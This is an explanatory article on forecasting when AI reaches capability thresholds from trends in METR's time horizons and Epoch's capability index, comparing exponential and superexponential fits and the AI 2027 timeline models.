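# Choosing indicators and trend fits for forecasting AI capability thresholds

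## From measurements to a forecast date

Trend extrapolation is a common way to forecast when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. The forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of AI systems and extends it, and the forecast is the date when the curve crosses a value that represents that level.

Forecasting a date takes four steps. First, the forecaster chooses an *indicator*, a measured quantity that stands in for capability, such as the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Second, the forecaster chooses a *threshold*, the value of the indicator taken to mark the milestone. Third, the forecaster chooses a *functional form*, meaning the type of curve, and fits it to the indicator's history. The last step is to find the date when the fitted curve crosses the threshold, which is only arithmetic. Nearly all the disagreement between forecasters comes from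 the first three steps. Those steps also assume that no phase transition (a change that ends the old relation between time and capability) lies between the last measurement and the threshold.

Forecasters in this field often use two indicators, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses the time horizon in hours of human work. The research group Epoch AI produces the ECI by merging many benchmarks into one score. Some forecasters prefer to track log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

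### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts that an AI system will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs, and the AI is usually much quicker.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person about a second, and the longest take about 30 hours. METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks, timed them, and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no successful timed attempt. AI models then tried each task several times, and each try counted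 as a pass or a fail.

The next step is a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to a number. For a given model it supposes that the chance of success on a task of human length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) explains that it fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each AI model, choosing the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. The same fit gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

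Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes in Kwa and colleagues' data. These values imply a $\beta$ very close to 1, and with $\beta = 1$ the formula becomes $p = h/(h+t)$. The fitted chance of success is therefore 80% on a 15-minute task and about 20% on a four-hour one. These are averages over very different tasks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third.

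The regression uses the logarithm of human time, so it assumes that each tenfold increase in that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this assumption fails between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

The fit can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR changed the record of Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger Anthropic model, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Real models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and a steep logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability. Accommodating them flattens the curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. The alternative curves METR tried gave recent 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to twice as high.

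### How an index puts models and benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is informative for only a short while. Weak models all score near zero on it, strong ones all score near 100%, and it can rank only the models in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by stitching benchmarks together. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with one formula:

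$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve is S-shaped because scores are assumed to rise about linearly with capability in the middle range and to level off gradually near their floor and ceiling. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link the benchmarks they did take.

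This closely resembles METR's regression, except that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, while the index's measure of difficulty is based on the pattern of AI scores. A benchmark counts as hard if otherwise strong models do badly on it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version of ECI, which keeps the formula and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly by Bayesian methods, giving a range of plausible values for each. It compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 points should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same progress would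 therefore appear much faster or slower depending on which raw score a forecaster used as the indicator.

The data do not fix the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Because the zero is arbitrary, a rise in ECI is meaningful in points per year but not as a percentage.

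A threshold on ECI has to be defined by reference to either a known model ("as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet") or a second indicator. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues had fitted a conversion of this kind, and their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon.

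Choosing a threshold is still a judgement with time horizons, even though an hour has a fixed meaning. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, 167 hours, partly because new employees often finish their initial training and start to produce value after about that long. The task suite contains no month-long tasks and nothing that requires working with other people. In a January post about the metric's limits, written by one of the paper's main authors, METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job unaided or only with a manager's usual feedback, and concludes that the existing tasks cannot answer the question.

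### The curves

After choosing an indicator and a threshold, the forecaster needs a functional form for the trend. In the table below, $y$ is the indicator and $t$ is time. The last column shows how much the forecast depends on the functional form by applying each curve to the same invented case, a time horizon that is now 16 hours and growing at a rate that would double it in 4.3 months. The quadratic also assumes that the doubling time halves over the first year, and the sigmoid also assumes a ceiling of 200 hours.

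| Curve | Formula | Months from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $y = a + bt$ | 59 |
| Sigmoid (logistic) | $y = L/(1 + e^{-k(t - t_m)})$ | 23 |
| Exponential | $y = a \cdot 2^{t/T}$ | 15 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | $\log_2 y = a + bt + ct^2$ | 10 |
| Hyperbolic | $y = A/(t_c - t)$ | 6 |

All five forecasts agree on the indicator's current value and rate of change, but their dates for the milestone range from half a year to nearly five years away.

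The linear curve adds the same number of hours each month, while the exponential multiplies the hours by the same factor, and its $T$ is the *doubling time*. A quadratic in the logarithm with positive $c$ has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. In the extreme case, the hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity at the finite date $t_c$. A sigmoid is nearly exponential while $y$ is far below the ceiling $L$, then flattens as it approaches $L$. If $L$ is below the threshold, as it would be if the ceiling in the table were 150 hours, the curve never crosses the threshold and there is no date to forecast.

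The word "linear" causes trouble here, because forecasters often plot horizons on a logarithmic axis and then speak of a linear trend. Taking logarithms of the exponential gives

$$\log_2 y = \log_2 a + \frac{t}{T}$$

which is a straight line in $t$ with slope $1/T$. Every $T$ months the logarithm goes up by 1, and adding 1 to a base-2 logarithm doubles the number of hours. A straight line in *log* hours is thus exponential growth in hours. METR gets its doubling times in just this way, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The same goes for converting between indicators. Ho and colleagues' capability score rose along a straight line at 0.55 units a year, and their conversion turns that into a time horizon that grows about 7.6-fold a year.

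### Reading off the date

For an exponential trend the crossing date needs one line of arithmetic. If the indicator is now $y_0$ and the threshold is $Y$, the wait is

$$T \times \log_2(Y / y_0)$$

In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a threshold of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings ($\log_2(167/16)$). At the 7-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues' original paper gave for 2019 to 2025, that would take 24 months. When METR (2026) released an enlarged suite of 228 tasks in January, it put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months, which shortens the forecast to 15 months. A doubling time of 105 days shortens it to 12 months.

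The starting point has since moved. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now handle tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, reaching a working month takes another 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months at that rate.

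The same calculation can forecast the level at a given date. In January 2026, the best measured horizon available to the researcher Ajeya Cotra was about five hours, and the long-run trend was slightly under two doublings a year, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40, because the recent trend might have been faster (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and the working week in Faisal's account puts the November frontier near that 80th percentile. The forecast was too low because it assumed too long a doubling time; its starting level was fine.

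Errors in the level are more forgiving, and a simple rule covers them. Suppose every horizon is too high by a factor $k$, so that the real starting point is $y_0/k$. The logarithm in the formula grows by $\log_2 k$, and the date slips by

$$T \times \log_2 k$$

Changing the starting time horizon by a factor of 2 shifts the forecast date by exactly one doubling time, however far off the threshold is. The effect of changing the doubling time grows with the number of doublings left. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with OpenAI's o1 model. Going from its 39-minute horizon to 167 hours takes 8 doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. Halving the starting horizon delays the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

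That comparison depends on how far away the threshold is, though. An error in the doubling time recurs at every remaining doubling, while an error in the level counts once, so the level matters relatively more as the threshold gets closer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's numbers to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in those completion times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Over the 15 months of the worked example, a 10% error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date by a month and a half, and a factor of 2.3 in the horizon shifts it by five months.

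The next table applies the rule, at a doubling time of 4.3 months, to several choices that change the level of the horizon.

| Choice or error | Factor in the level | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean of human times (METR) | 1.25 | 1.4 months |
| Only the private tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR) | 1.7 | 3 months |
| Systematic error in human times (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 | 5 months |
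| 80% success instead of 50% (Kwa and colleagues) | about 5 | 10 months |
| Visual computer use instead of software (METR) | 40 to 100 | 23 to 29 months |

The bottom two rows are different milestones more than errors, and people who quote "the" date for month-long tasks rarely say which one they mean. Sampling error can be just as large. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is further than the whole way from 16 hours to a working month. (Much of that uncertainty is common to all models, since an unluckily easy set of tasks flatters every one of them, and so the trend is better known than any single point on it.)

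The rule holds only if the factor $k$ is the same for old models and new ones. If $k$ grows with task length, it changes the slope of the trend line, and the doubling time is wrong too. METR's January suite gives some reason to worry about this, because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and people had been successfully timed on only 5 of them. If the estimates for the rest are too high, they inflate the newest models' horizons but not the older models'. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a similar bias that can't be tested with the available data.

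### Errors in hours and errors in log hours

Fitting a curve means making the gaps between the curve and the data as small as possible, usually by minimising the sum of their squares. For a time horizon, the forecaster can measure the gaps in hours or in log hours, and this choice can change which curve fits best.

Suppose four yearly measurements gave horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 12 hours. Two candidate fits are an exponential that doubles each year and the hyperbola $12/(4 - t)$, where $t$ is the number of years since the first measurement.

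| Year | Invented horizon | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Squared error, hours | | 16 | 12 |
| Squared error, doublings | | 0.34 | 3.9 |

The forecast depends on whether error is measured in hours or log hours. In hours, the hyperbola fits better. It is two hours out in each of the first three years and exact in the last, while the exponential has a single four-hour miss, which gives a larger total squared error. In log hours, the exponential fits much better, because being two hours out when the truth is one hour means being wrong by a factor of three. A year later, the exponential reaches 16 hours and the hyperbola goes to infinity.

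Even when each family is given the parameters that fit best on each measure, the hyperbola fits better in hours (0.42 against 0.47) and the exponential fits better in doublings (0.10 against 0.25), so the result does not come from a poor choice of curves.

Two fits can be compared only on the same error measure. This is easy to miss with $R^2$, the share of the data's variation that a curve accounts for, because it has no units. An $R^2$ of 0.96 in log hours and one of 0.98 in hours describe different variation, so the higher figure does not show that its curve is better. Comparing the curves requires converting both sets of predictions to one scale and recomputing the errors.

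Log hours are usually the more sensible scale for time horizons because METR's uncertainty is multiplicative, historically about a factor of 2 in each direction. An estimate of ten hours could mean anything from 5 to 20 hours, and an estimate of one minute could mean 30 seconds to two minutes. In a fit in hours, the newest few models would determine the result almost entirely, and they are near the end of the task suite and the hardest to measure. The drawback of log hours is that a threefold error in the horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that managed tasks of a second or so, weighs as much as a threefold error at the frontier. METR accepts this in its January post, on the grounds that the long-run slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

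## The case for an exponential trend

The exponential became the standard curve for time horizons with the March 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues. The study used 97 tasks from HCAST that take a minute or more and seven machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each. The team wrote another 66 tasks, named SWAA, which are single steps of a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds. Thirteen models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), attempted each task about eight times. GPT-2 could not run in the software that lets a model act on a computer, so the researchers gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, where GPT-3, a far more capable model, had also scored zero.

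The fitted doubling time was 212 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The $R^2$ was 0.96 or higher, depending on the exact data and method. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days.

The team added the very short tasks, SWAA, late in the study. Its exploratory work used only HCAST and RE-Bench, on nine models from 2023 and 2024, and found a doubling time of about six months. Dropping the two 2023 models cut this to three months, which made any extrapolation look fragile. SWAA allowed the team to measure older models as well. In the study's best test on unseen data, the team took the 2023 to 2025 trend on the longer tasks alone (a doubling time of 191 days) and extended it backwards. The extended trend was close to the measured horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, none of which were used to fit it.

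### Reasons for preferring it

A linear trend in hours is easy to rule out. The best horizon rose to about nine minutes over the nearly five years from GPT-2 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, then gained another 50 minutes in the next 15 months. Kwa and colleagues found that a hyperbola also fits poorly.

Their main argument against more flexible curves is that they had only 11 frontier models to fit, and an exponential has just two parameters, a level and a doubling time. They considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows. Because it includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, it can never fit past data worse, but with 11 points a slightly better fit could easily be noise. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve, because when the data show no sign of slowing, small differences in them lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

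Growth has also been smooth when there were reasons to expect a jump. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reviews arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), and several had trained models much bigger than GPT-4. The horizon still rose only somewhat faster than before, to a little over two hours with GPT-5.

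The slope changes little under changes in method that shift individual horizons considerably. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time barely changed. A commenter on the blog post *How to game the METR plot* dropped the logistic curve and estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length. This widened the confidence intervals but left the overall trend much the same.

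The claim that other kinds of work show similar trends has weaker support. METR reports exponential growth in several other domains, at very different levels. Kwa and colleagues also looked for similar trends within their own suite, marking each of the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the environment changes by itself. Models did worse on messier tasks, but on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and cleaner halves. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, growth was again exponential, with a doubling time of 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on Kwa and colleagues' suite. They suspect the gap comes from bad time estimates. Annotators had put the easiest bugs at about four minutes, but people who fixed four of them took 33 minutes on average. Underestimating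 the time for easy bugs makes the early models look weaker than they were and the trend steeper.

None of METR's tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, though, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Evidence from messier work gives the exponential trend less support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with company data on tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would only shift the forecast date, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implies. If that continues, the doubling time for checkable tasks does not apply to messy work.

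METR's November update leaves the question open. It added tasks that need judgement, such as designing an evaluation for METR's own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The newest models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is progress, but a doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades.

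### How steady scores become doubling horizons

*How to game the METR plot* raises the more basic objection that the exponential follows almost automatically from METR's method. Its author recovered the exponential trend using each model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks it had passed, and assuming the same logistic slope for every model.

A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied in the comments that the logistic curve does not cause the exponential trend. Replacing it with a deliberately silly alternative also gave an exponential. In the researcher's view, the trend is exponential because METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on those tasks rise at a roughly steady rate.

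A simplified model shows why these two facts are enough. Suppose that an AI passes every task shorter than its horizon $h$ and fails every longer one. If the task lengths run evenly, in logarithms, from $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$, its score is

$$S = \frac{\log h - \log t_{\min}}{\log t_{\max} - \log t_{\min}}$$

so a score that rises in a straight line makes $\log h$ rise in a straight line, and $h$ grows exponentially. From one second to 30 hours is about 16.7 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon should take about 6 percentage points of score. Real scores come close to this. Another commenter gives 66% for OpenAI's o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons on the original suite were 94 and 289 minutes. Those 9 points bought 1.6 doublings, or 5.6 points each.

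In these terms, a seven-month doubling time means gaining about 10 points a year, and a four-month doubling time about 18. The trend could have failed, because a year without progress in raw scores would have flattened it. But under this explanation, the exponential also results partly from how METR spaced its tasks. A forecaster who expects it to continue is expecting scores to keep rising steadily on ever longer tasks.

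The raw scores rest on few tasks. In 2025 the frontier moved through the one-to-four-hour range, where the original suite had only 14 tasks, so passing one or two more tasks could noticeably change a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the topics of these tasks are public and many are security contests and machine-learning problems, which developers have their own reasons to train for. Such training would make METR's trend rise faster than general ability.

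### Which years to fit

If growth had followed a single exponential since 2019, the doubling time would be about the same over any stretch of years, apart from noise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update that enlarged the suite, shows that it instead varies widely with the years chosen. The last column of the table projects the frontier horizon in November 2026 from each doubling time on the enlarged suite, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

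| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

The choice of years matters more here than the choice of task suite. Part of the speed-up since 2023 comes from the change of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepens any line drawn between them. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the top row combines old and new measurements. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

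A trend fitted over a long window can hide a recent change. The later conference version of Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes and still gave a doubling time of about seven months.

A single model can greatly change a trend fitted to a short window. For example, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 104 days from 2024 models, while ryan_greenblatt put it at about 185 days during 2024 and about 135 days during 2025. Forecasters may also be tempted to start the window where growth seems to pick up, which builds the speed-up into the fit.

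The fit since 2023 (the middle row) was the most accurate. It implied 37 hours, close to the working week of about 40 hours that Faisal reports for the best models in November 2026. The fit since 2019 implied about half the reported figure, and the fit since 2024 implied more than twice that figure. This is only one test, and the November figure comes from a newer suite whose human times are mostly estimates, but the result counts against always trusting the most recent points.

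### The 2025 forecast against later measurements

The original seven-month trend can now be checked against 21 months of new data. The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour in February 2025 and compares projections using doubling times of seven and four months with METR's later measurements. The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from the enlarged suite, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

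| Frontier model | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.4 hours | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8.0 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
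| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 3.6 hours | 9.5 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| Best models, November 2026 | 8 hours | 38 hours | about 40 hours |

The seven-month forecast was much too slow. From GPT-5 onwards it lies below the bottom of every interval. Even a forecast starting from the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval, 106 minutes, reaches only 6.4 hours by March 2026, below the 8.5-hour lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, so an unluckily low starting point can't explain the gap. The comparison also slightly favours the forecast, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the long-run line when Kwa and colleagues drew it. By November 2026 the frontier was five times as high as a seven-month doubling time implied, about 16 months ahead of the forecast.

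A four-month doubling time stays within every interval, but its close match in the last row is partly due to the starting point. Measured from o3 instead, growth to 40 hours averages one doubling every 4.4 months.

The final eight months are the least certain part of the record. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, along with its warning about readings above 16 hours. The March interval includes both 8.5 and 55 hours. Growth from 8.5 hours in March to 40 in November would mean a doubling every 3.6 months, while starting from 55 hours would mean no growth. These two points therefore can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

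The forecast for month-long tasks has also moved earlier. Kwa and colleagues estimated that a horizon of 167 hours would arrive in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about January 2028, well before that interval begins, even if the doubling time returned to seven months. They also extrapolated from the 2024 to 2025 trend alone, with much less confidence because it contained only six models. That forecast put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, and it now looks much better than the main one.

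### Whether a new doubling time counts as a failure

An exponential forecast requires the horizon to grow by a constant factor each month, and it specifies a value for that factor. The value from 2019 to 2025 was wrong for the following 21 months. Because the factor in an exponential can't change, a single exponential from 2019 to 2026 has also failed, and anyone who moves the doubling time from seven months to four concedes this.

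The measurements still fit a narrower claim well, that growth since about 2023 or 2024 has been roughly exponential at a faster rate than before. Newsroom America likewise describes the November results on checkable tasks as continuing along an exponential trajectory. But this version loses some of the simplicity that was a reason to prefer the exponential. Two exponentials joined at a break need four parameters (a level, two doubling times and the date of the change), while a hyperbola needs two and a quadratic in the logarithm needs three.

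Kwa and colleagues expected the growth rate to change. They thought that training models to act over many steps would speed growth up, that limits on computing power would slow it somewhat, and that AI's own contribution to research would speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. They also suggested that later work test statistically for a change in slope. The speed-up is therefore compatible with their view of AI progress, but it shows that their narrow range of dates left out most of the real uncertainty, as they had warned.

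Opinions differ on how long the faster rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizeable share of compute spending. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports for November 2026, so the slowdown has not yet appeared.

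An exponential forecast has to include a doubling time. If forecasters may choose a new one after every surprise, no series of measurements could count against the exponential, and a steadily steepening trend would look like a string of exponentials. Starting from a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a four-month doubling time implies about 320 hours a year later, and a seven-month doubling time implies about 130. METR could distinguish these even with its usual error of a factor of two in a single estimate, if it has tasks long enough to measure them.

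## The case for a trend that steepens

Some forecasters expected doubling times to keep shrinking before METR had measured much of a speed-up. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model behind its dates gave a 45% weight to superexponential growth in the time horizon. When the group defended the model in late 2025, it agreed that the recent data were weak evidence for steepening and said that it relied more on two conceptual arguments.

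### Why later doublings might come faster

One argument for a steepening trend is that longer tasks depend more on general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, such as knowing a particular programming tool, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take more skill at planning, dividing up work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills apply to a whole project and to each of its parts, so an AI that improves at them should improve on all long tasks at once. AI 2027 guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each of those steps is between five and six doublings. If every doubling is 10% easier than the one before, the difficulty of a doubling falls to $0.9^6$, or 53%, of its starting level after six doublings.

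Each doubling of task length could instead require more new skill than the last. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal points out that an amateur can often do a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job usually needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and examples of short tasks are far more plentiful. Nobody has measured how much new skill each doubling takes, so both sides are generalising from their own experience of human work.

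The other argument starts from an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length. If there is no length at which such an AI starts to fail, its time horizon is infinite. An exponential trend is finite on every date, however short its doubling time, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point before then. Kwa and colleagues made the same point in the paper that introduced the time horizon measure.

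A difficulty is that METR's horizon depends on how often the AI succeeds, and not on whether it does better than people. People also fail more often on longer tasks. An AI that was always slightly better than they are could still drop below 50% on ten-year projects, which would make its horizon finite. The AI 2027 authors conceded this in their original write-up and later answered it with a thought experiment. Suppose that human programmers worked 100 times as fast. In the time allowed for one attempt they could make 100, and if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

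$$1 - (1 - p)^{100}$$

This passes 80% once $p$ reaches 1.6%. With a million attempts, $p$ needs to be only 1.6 in a million. A fast enough AI could therefore have an unlimited horizon even if single attempts at long tasks nearly always failed.

The argument is much stronger for work that is easy to check, though, because the programmers must be able to tell which attempt succeeded. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but 90% horizons of only hours or days on the same tasks.

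There is some evidence that AI success rates now fall no faster with task length than human ones do. If the slope $\beta$ in METR's logistic formula is no steeper for an AI than for people, an AI that is ahead on long tasks stays ahead on even longer ones. One contributor to the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that AI slopes had roughly matched the human slope by Claude Opus 4.5. The contributor calls the trend noisy, because it became statistically significant across companies only with that model, and prefers to extrapolate the time horizon itself.

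Even if the second argument is right, it doesn't establish when the steepening begins. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before the horizon became infinite. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, guesses from his own experience of coding projects that the steepening becomes substantial between week-long and month-long tasks. The best models' horizons have only just reached a working week, so if he is right, almost all of METR's measurements come from before the steepening becomes substantial.

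### The parameter that sets the date

AI 2027's timelines model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

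Call the first doubling time $T$ and the ratio between successive doubling times $d$, here 0.9. Then $n$ doublings take

$$T(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{n-1}) = T\,\frac{1 - d^n}{1 - d}$$

If $d$ is below 1, this total never exceeds $T/(1-d)$, however many doublings there are. With the model's values the limit is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, and at that point the horizon is infinite. Solving for the horizon at time $t$ gives

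$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{(1-d)\,t}{T}\right)^{-q}, \qquad q = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/d)}$$

When $d$ is 0.5, $q$ is 1 and the curve is the ordinary hyperbola. When $d$ is 0.9, $q$ is about 6.6, and the curve stays close to an exponential for much longer before it shoots up.

How much $d$ matters depends on the threshold. The table gives the wait for each threshold in months, starting from the frontier of November 2026, with a horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. A working year is 2,000 hours.

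| Ratio $d$ | Working month | Working year | Ten working years | 100 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 7.4 | 20 | 32 | 44 | never |
| 0.92 | 7.1 | 17 | 24 | 29 | 45 |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 36 |
| 0.85 | 6.8 | 14 | 18 | 21 | 24 |

Varying $d$ over its whole range shifts the date by less than three weeks for month-long tasks, but by nearly two years for a threshold of 100 years. The AI 2027 forecasters disagreed widely about the threshold. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

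In December 2025 the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group now calls $d$ the "doubling difficulty growth factor" and sets it at 0.92 in the median case. The new model also measures the difficulty of a doubling in *effective compute* instead of months. Effective compute is the computing power that would be needed to train an equally good AI with the methods of a fixed reference year. Each doubling of the horizon takes $d$ times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before.

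The conversion back to calendar time makes the model more sensitive to $d$ than the table suggests. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so later doublings take longer, although AI's help with research has the opposite effect. One reader of the model's website reported that setting $d$ to 1 moved the automated coder to 2042. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that $d$ alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI 2027 team's forecasts with Lifland, got a smaller effect with different settings for the other parameters. A pure exponential delayed his date by five years, to 2034, and an exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

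Changing a parameter that nobody can measure shifts the AI Futures Model's forecast by two decades. A METR researcher who built a simpler model to forecast the same thing considers this much sensitivity unjustified. The simpler model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

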